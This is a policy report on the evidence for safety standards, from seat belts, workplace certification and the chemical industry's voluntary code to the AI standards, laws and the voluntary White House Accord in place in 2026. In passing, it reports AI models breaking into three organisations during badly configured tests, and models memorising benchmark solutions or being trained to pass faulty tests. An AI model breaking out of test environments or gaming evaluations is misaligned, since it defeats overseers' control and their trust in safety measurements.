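In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive faster or less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. He used trends from before the federal car safety standards to estimate how many people would have died without them, and found that the actual number was about the same. He thought the standards had made occupants safer in each crash, but that more crashes and more pedestrian deaths had cancelled the benefit.

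A calculation like Kahane's could miss some of this effect because it estimates how many belted drivers would have died without belts in the crashes they had. Some of those crashes might not have happened if the drivers had felt less safe.

Drivers would have to become much more reckless to cancel out the protection a seat belt gives them. If a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, close to NHTSA's estimate for front seats, a driver would need to have 82% more crashes to face the same risk of death as before. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so any extra recklessness by drivers makes pedestrians less safe.

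Critics replied that Peltzman's result depended on his forecast of deaths without regulation, which changed with the years and variables he chose. Later researchers had better evidence because American states introduced seat-belt laws at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared these states in a 2003 study and found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more. But they estimated a smaller benefit than NHTSA had.

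Risk compensation doesn't seem to have cancelled the benefit of seat belts, but it could still matter for other technologies. In Stafford and colleagues' model, countries are tempted to use safer AI when they would otherwise have held back.

### Workplaces with a safety certificate

Many safety standards concern how a company is run rather than equipment such as seat belts. OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work, specified procedures for companies to adopt but did not set a maximum number of injuries. It became the basis of the present standard, ISO 45001.

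Companies can hire an independent auditor to certify that they follow such a standard. The auditor reads documents, interviews managers and workers, and inspects the workplace, according to the US Department of Labor's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*. The auditor returns every year, repeats the full audit every three years, and can withdraw the certificate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification reduced the total by another 20%. Cases serious enough for a worker to change jobs or have restricted duties fell by 24%.

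To estimate the effect of certification, the study matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how injuries changed at both. For example, suppose injuries fell from ten a year to seven at a certified factory and from ten to nine at its match. The certified factory would probably have had one fewer injury even without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is the other two.

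BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022) says the research covered about 300 certified workplaces and presents it as conclusive proof. BSI sells certification, and this claim is too strong because certification may coincide with other changes. A factory might get a new manager who cares about safety, replaces old machines and also applies for a certificate. If the uncertified factory it was matched with had no such manager, any improvement from the manager's other changes would look like an effect of the certificate.

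If safer companies are more likely to seek certification, a buyer can rely on a certificate to find a safe supplier even if certification didn't make that supplier safer. A government that makes certification compulsory gets only the reduction in accidents that certification itself causes, because careless companies would be certified too. That reduction might also be smaller for companies that want only the certificate than for those that volunteer.

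*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. Safety improved after certification, and it improved more at companies with complex operations in which a problem at one stage quickly affects the next. This suggests that management standards can help with complicated systems as well as simple machines.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

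In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to join. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the association did this partly to avoid stricter government regulation.

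Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress and chose their own targets. A company had to work on reducing waste, for example, but the code did not say by how much. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

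King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough to reduce pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, the opposite of the selection found with OHSAS 18001. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers have more to learn from the programme and more to gain from the protection it gives their reputation.

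After joining, members improved no faster than other companies. In one analysis they improved more slowly. In another, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant. The second analysis is less informative because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Companies outside the Responsible Care programme did at least as well as members, so the members' reductions alone don't show that the programme worked.

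*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a stronger method on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It relied on factors that would affect whether a company joined the programme but would not directly affect how much a particular plant polluted. For example, political pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also bring its plant in Louisiana into the programme. Because the Louisiana plant's own pollution did not prompt the decision, researchers can use plants like it to estimate the effect of membership. Plants in the programme released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. The average plant in the study cut its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to losing almost four years of progress.

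The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for selection, however, the researchers concluded that membership had reduced members' accidents by 69.3%.

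The size of this effect is very uncertain. In their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the actual rate at other plants. Members may have run unusually dangerous plants, but the estimate depends heavily on the correction for this difference. The estimated reduction was also statistically significant only at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. Matching similar plants instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a fall of roughly 30%.

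Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what each costs the company. An explosion destroys equipment, raises insurance premiums and leads to lawsuits, so managers gain by preventing one. Reducing legal pollution may require expensive new equipment and bring the company no profit. This supports Cihon's view that standards need enforcement when outsiders bear the harm.

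### Independent checks on the chemical industry

Outside checks might have made Responsible Care work better. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaigning organisation telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their calls two years later, only a quarter of the plants would or could provide the information. The association then required certification by independent auditors from 2005.

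Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared how accidents changed at plants inside and outside a voluntary self-regulation program after it began requiring third-party certification, and found that the requirement had no significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examined pollution from 821 plants over the same years and also found no discernible effect on average.

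Li and colleagues suggest that certification added little to accident prevention because companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents. They also found that membership no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010. The early benefits may have worn off, or other companies may have caught up by copying members' practices. If they did catch up, the programme could have made chemical plants safer without leaving a measurable difference between members and non-members.

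These explanations don't account for the pollution result, where the programme had been failing and auditors had plenty to improve. Auditors can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste, but if the standard sets no limit on waste, the company can pass without reducing it.

### What government inspections add

Researchers can avoid most of the selection problem by studying companies chosen at random, as in a clinical trial. It is hard to make randomly chosen companies adopt a standard, but a government can randomly choose which workplaces to inspect.

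The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be very inaccurate. Inspectors often visit after an accident. A factory that averages four injuries a year might have eight in an unlucky year, be inspected, and then return to four. The inspection would seem to have halved injuries, although the drop was due to chance.

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to a US House of Representatives committee). The researchers found no harm to employment,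 wages, sales or company survival.

The same safety rules applied to both groups, so the study measures the effect of adding inspections to those rules. It probably understates the full effect of enforcement, because the uninspected workplaces also knew that an inspector might come. If the government stopped all inspections, injuries might rise by more than 9%.

The 9% reduction from random inspections is smaller than the 20% reduction from OHSAS 18001 certification, but the evidence for it is much stronger. The two figures also measure different things, because certification involves annual audits of companies that asked for them, while the random inspections included companies that did not want to be inspected.

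### When standards worked

The cases differ in who checked that companies followed the standard and what happened if they did not:

| Standard | Who checked | Consequence of failing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler rules | State and insurance inspectors | Owner couldn't legally use the boiler | Explosions became rarer, partly for other reasons |
| US vehicle standards | Manufacturers, with government tests | Recalls and penalties | Required equipment saved many lives |
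| OHSAS 18001 | Hired auditors | Loss of certificate | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The companies themselves, later with peer reviews | Pressure from other members | Probably fewer accidents at first, but more pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors | Possible loss of membership | No detectable further improvement |
| Workplace rules in California | Government inspectors | Fines and orders to fix hazards | 9% fewer injuries after random inspections |

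The successful standards dealt with measurable hazards. Boilers have a pressure limit, and injuries are common enough to show within a few years whether a factory's precautions work. Rare disasters don't provide this feedback. A factory that cuts its hand injuries by 20% may not have reduced its chance of an explosion at all.

Engineers also knew what caused the harm and how to prevent it. A boiler bursts if the pressure is too high for the shell, and a seat belt stops a passenger from hitting the windscreen. OHSAS 18001 shows that a standard can help without specifying a technical remedy, but it still relied on managers who could recognise an unguarded machine or a slippery floor.

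Independent checks seem to help less reliably than their supporters expect. Auditors were part of OHSAS 18001's apparent success, but adding them to Responsible Care had no clear effect. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes combine impartial evaluation with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Someone must also be able to make a company fix the faults that an audit finds.

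Trade associations are badly placed to punish members that break safety standards, because competition law limits how far companies can punish each other and members may not want to. King and Lenox therefore recommend penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't compete with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission filled this role in nuclear power.

These conditions come from a few cases, most of which differ in several ways at once. Only the California study isolates one condition, inspection by a government that can punish violations.

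### Whether the leader's own standards were safer

None of these studies compares standards written by a technological leader with standards written by anyone else, so they can't show that a leader's standards are safer. Responsible Care comes closest to a test, because the companies that joined tended to be larger and better known. DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it had reason to join even if smaller companies did nothing. Yet members were dirtier than expected for their size and line of business, and they did no better on pollution than companies outside the programme. But a large company isn't always the most technologically advanced, and the early reduction in accidents may have been real.

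A manufacturer can contribute to safety without leading its industry. Volvo, a fairly small Swedish company, introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent. But in the early 1980s, well after federal rules required belts in new cars, fewer than one in five American drivers wore them. Use rose sharply after states began to fine people for not wearing them.

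## Who writes AI standards, and whether they change what developers do

If the country or company with the best AI wrote the rules for everyone else, a lead could make AI safer well beyond the leader's own products. The White House expects the leader to set the standards. Research on other industries suggests that having the best technology brings some influence over standards, but that attending the right meetings or controlling a large market can matter more.

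### Three explanations of who sets standards

The simplest explanation for a leader's influence over standards is technical strength. Followers copy the leader's methods because they work, and engineers who have built the best systems have more to contribute to standards committees. The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli went further in 1999, describing international standard-setting as a scientific search for the best solution, in which national rivalry and commercial interests hardly matter.

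Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, put more weight on organised participation. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) allow one member organisation per country. Their committees settle the scope of a standard first and the details later, and they can't return to an earlier stage unless members reject the whole draft. A company that hears about a proposal late may find that others have already made the main decisions.

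Most European countries have one national standards body, which tells companies about new proposals and works out a single national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies. Many earn their money by selling their own standards and share news of international plans only with their members, so American companies often learn of these plans late and the country struggles to agree on a single position.

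Büthe and Mattli (2010) tested this explanation in *Standards for global markets* with 1,385 responses from manufacturers in the United States and four European countries. Among the Europeans, 93% wanted committees to develop standards mainly at the international level, compared with 52% of the Americans. American firms more often found that the first proposal for an international standard differed from what they already did. The United States and Europe were about equally powerful, and the science is the same in both places, so neither power nor technical merit explains the gap well. Firms that managed to change a draft mostly credited getting involved early.

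The survey dates from 2001–02 and covers five industries, including chemicals and medical devices, so it may be a poor guide to AI.

The third explanation is market size. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that European Union (EU) rules spread because companies want European customers and often find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. Rules spread this way only if the EU is able and willing to enforce strict rules and a separate version for Europe would cost too much.

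In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the EU's AI Act to spread this way, particularly among large American companies. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about training would probably affect the model everywhere. A rule about what a chatbot may say is easier to confine to one country, because the company can add a filter there.

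### Who influences AI standards now

ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in October 2017. By 2024 it had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Most of its members were general standards organisations without deep expertise in AI. Government institutes that test frontier models could help, but each country has only one seat, which usually belongs to its national standards body.

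China has organised its participation most deliberately. A national committee mirrors the work of SC 42, and more than 400 people attended its meeting in December 2025, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The committee wants to turn Chinese standards into international ones, submit more proposals to SC 42 and lead its work on governance and trustworthiness (SESEC, 2025).

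Chinese companies take part in this effort. At a meeting described in SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026), Huawei reported on SC 42, and Alibaba reported on internet standards for how AI agents work together securely. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* contrasts this state-led system with the industry-led systems in America and Europe.

China took part in 465 ISO committees across all subjects in 2005 and 668 in 2021, when it ranked third behind Britain and Germany, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). It now ranks first, according to ISO's secretary-general, quoted in the state newspaper China Daily. Chinese experts sit on about 99% of ISO's technical committees, and China leads about 10% of them. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* reports that American engagement has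 levelled off or declined.

These figures count seats and don't show whose proposals ended up in the standards. Some also overstate China's usual presence. SESEC reports that China supplied 29 of the more than 100 delegates when SC 42's parent committee met in November 2025, but the meeting was in Chengdu, China. Each country has only one vote in the final ballot, however many delegates it sends. According to AICGS (2011), Americans have long complained that European countries get round this limit by voting as a bloc.

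American companies have had more influence through their products than through committees. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, although no standards body had approved it. The first version didn't specify how a system should check whether a user had permission to connect, and the developers added this only in March 2025. A technological leader can set a de facto standard quickly, but rivals that adopt the standard may also adopt its security gaps.

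Safety policies spread more slowly. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and other companies followed. Governments adopted the idea in 2025, when California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such a policy and the EU put a similar requirement into a code of practice.

Companies also influence rules by lobbying. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who says Trump delayed signing after industry objected.

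The EU is the best test of whether a large market gives a government influence over AI developers, because none of its companies leads in frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed its code of practice, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU has also postponed some of its strictest rules, which suggests that a large market gives a government influence only if the government is willing to use it.

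None of the three explanations implies that the resulting standard will be safe. In 1986, a Japanese consumer safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. Büthe and Mattli report that the official reason was that Japanese snow was different, and that Japanese ski makers had asked for the standard.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Some standards govern a process. They might require a company to keep a list of risks and name someone responsible for each. Others set a result that the product must achieve, as the boiler codes did with pressure. Most AI standards are of the first kind:

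| Standard or law | Status | Process or measured result | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use since December 2023 | Process | Auditors hired by the company |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Late, and the legal duties are postponed | Mostly process | Mostly the developer itself |
| EU code for general-purpose models | In use since 2025 | Process, with required tests | The EU's AI Office and outside evaluators |
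| CAISI's agent standards | In preparation | Not yet settled | Nobody yet |
| China's standard for generative AI services | In force since November 2025 | Both | Developers and regulators |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Process | State authorities |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Passed | Mainly process | Outside auditors |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Process | Auditors hired by the company, and its board |

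ISO/IEC 42001 applies to AI the approach that OHSAS 18001 took to workplace safety. It requires a company to set goals, assess risks, assign responsibilities and review its own performance, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and the following year its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that a company has isolated its tests properly, though one company's failure can't show that the standard is useless.

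**The European standards** would turn the AI Act's general duties into technical instructions for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that followed them would be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and later aimed for the end of 2026. The EU then amended the law to delay the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for some systems, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for others.

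**The EU code of practice** covers models such as GPT-6 Astra, and the delay doesn't affect it. Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a safety policy, test their most capable models, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still follow the law behind the code. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

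**CAISI**, the American testing body, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It is interested in how agents prove their identity, connect to other systems and resist hijacking. Its parent agency, NIST, is trying to help formal committees reach consensus sooner by writing "zero drafts" of standards and collecting comments on them before the committees begin work, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards institute.

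China has the clearest example of a standard that requires measured results. Its chatbot rules come from the national cybersecurity committee. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) identifies this committee as separate from the one that mirrors SC 42. A 2024 document from the cybersecurity committee, the basis of the current national standard, covered 31 risks. Testers had to ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

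The 31 risks mainly concern what a chatbot says, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still break out of a test environment. China has also published a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks, which is closer to ISO/IEC 42001. The institute that runs China's AI standards committee expects standards around the world to focus more on products and less on organisations, according to a presentation published by SESEC (2025).

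**American states** have passed AI laws. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, far below the EU's maximum. In October 2026 California added a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

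### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of protection:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous skills, for example in hacking or biology, and for signs that they are entering computer systems in unintended ways.
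2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and fix any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Somebody independent of the company assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the team and the auditor and make sure that the company corrects its faults.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "self-policing" by companies, according to Crowell & Moring. It contains no penalties, and companies need not publish what their auditors find. Each company also chooses its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass after very different examinations.

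The Accord does not limit how fast its signatories develop AI, so in Gan's model it does nothing to slow the race. Amodei wants legislation to go further than the Accord. Three of his five principles, on risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, overlap with it. The other two would limit the use of AI to build better AI and slow frontier AI development as a whole, and the Accord contains nothing similar.

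On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet.

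Under this timetable, the auditors start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards they will check. Because the standards are internal, a company could pass its audit by setting easy standards. The six companies also promised to meet regularly to establish common standards. That could solve this problem, but the leading developers would still be writing their own rules. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

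The Accord could still give safety staff a direct route to the board, and a company that ignores its auditor will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about a danger. But the chemical industry's voluntary programme also had codes, outside auditors and pressure from other members, and adding the auditors made no detectable difference.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The Accord resembles an earlier set of voluntary promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models, protect the weights and label AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half.

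The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise matters most for preventing the theft of a technological lead. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But without documentation, outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its promise.

Companies have also been slow to keep the promises they made at the Seoul summit. Twenty eventually signed the commitments, but METR counted 12 with published safety policies in December 2025. Even a company with a policy can fall short. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment to be open about its tests.

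Laws have at least changed what companies publish. Anthropic released a document explaining how it would comply with the California law shortly before it took effect. But when a law requires a company to follow its own policy, the law's effect depends on how clearly the company wrote that policy. In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its policy required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the policy required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

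All this evidence concerns whether companies carry out procedures or publish documents. No known study has shown that an AI standard, code or law reduced accidents, misuse or loss of control. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and most of the other rules are newer.

Such a study would also be hard to do. Researchers learned about seat-belt laws by comparing states that passed them at different times, but a frontier company sells the same model in California and Texas, so a California law could change the model in both. Researchers could instead compare developers just above and just below the size at which a law applies, but there are too few of them for a reliable result. Companies would also have to report incidents consistently before and after a standard took effect, and most have only recently begun reporting them.

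### Standards that rely on faulty tests

Standards that require a measured result avoid some of these problems, because an inspector can run the test. But the test can be wrong, as it was with SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known measure of AI coding ability. Its 500 tasks come from real software projects. An AI system writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. The name includes "Verified" because OpenAI paid experienced programmers to screen the tasks in 2024.

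In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Suppose a government had required coding agents to score 90% on this benchmark before companies could use them in hospitals. The faulty tests that OpenAI found affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the total. If those tests accepted only the original programmer's solution, an agent that solved every problem correctly in its own way would score 84% and be kept out of hospitals. An agent that had memorised the original solutions could score 100% and be approved, although it might be useless on a new problem.

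A company whose sales depend on a test has a reason to train its models for that test. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but it also makes faults in the questions harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI's screening of test questions in 2024 missed errors that became obvious only once models were good enough for people to ask why they still failed some questions.

A process standard has the same problem, because an auditor who confirms that a company tested its model before release still has to know whether the test was any good. A standard could require developers to replace leaked questions, to stop using a test once its errors are larger than the differences between models, and to have someone independent check a sample of both the passes and the failures. So far, the Accord's signatories have left these choices to each company and the auditor it hires.
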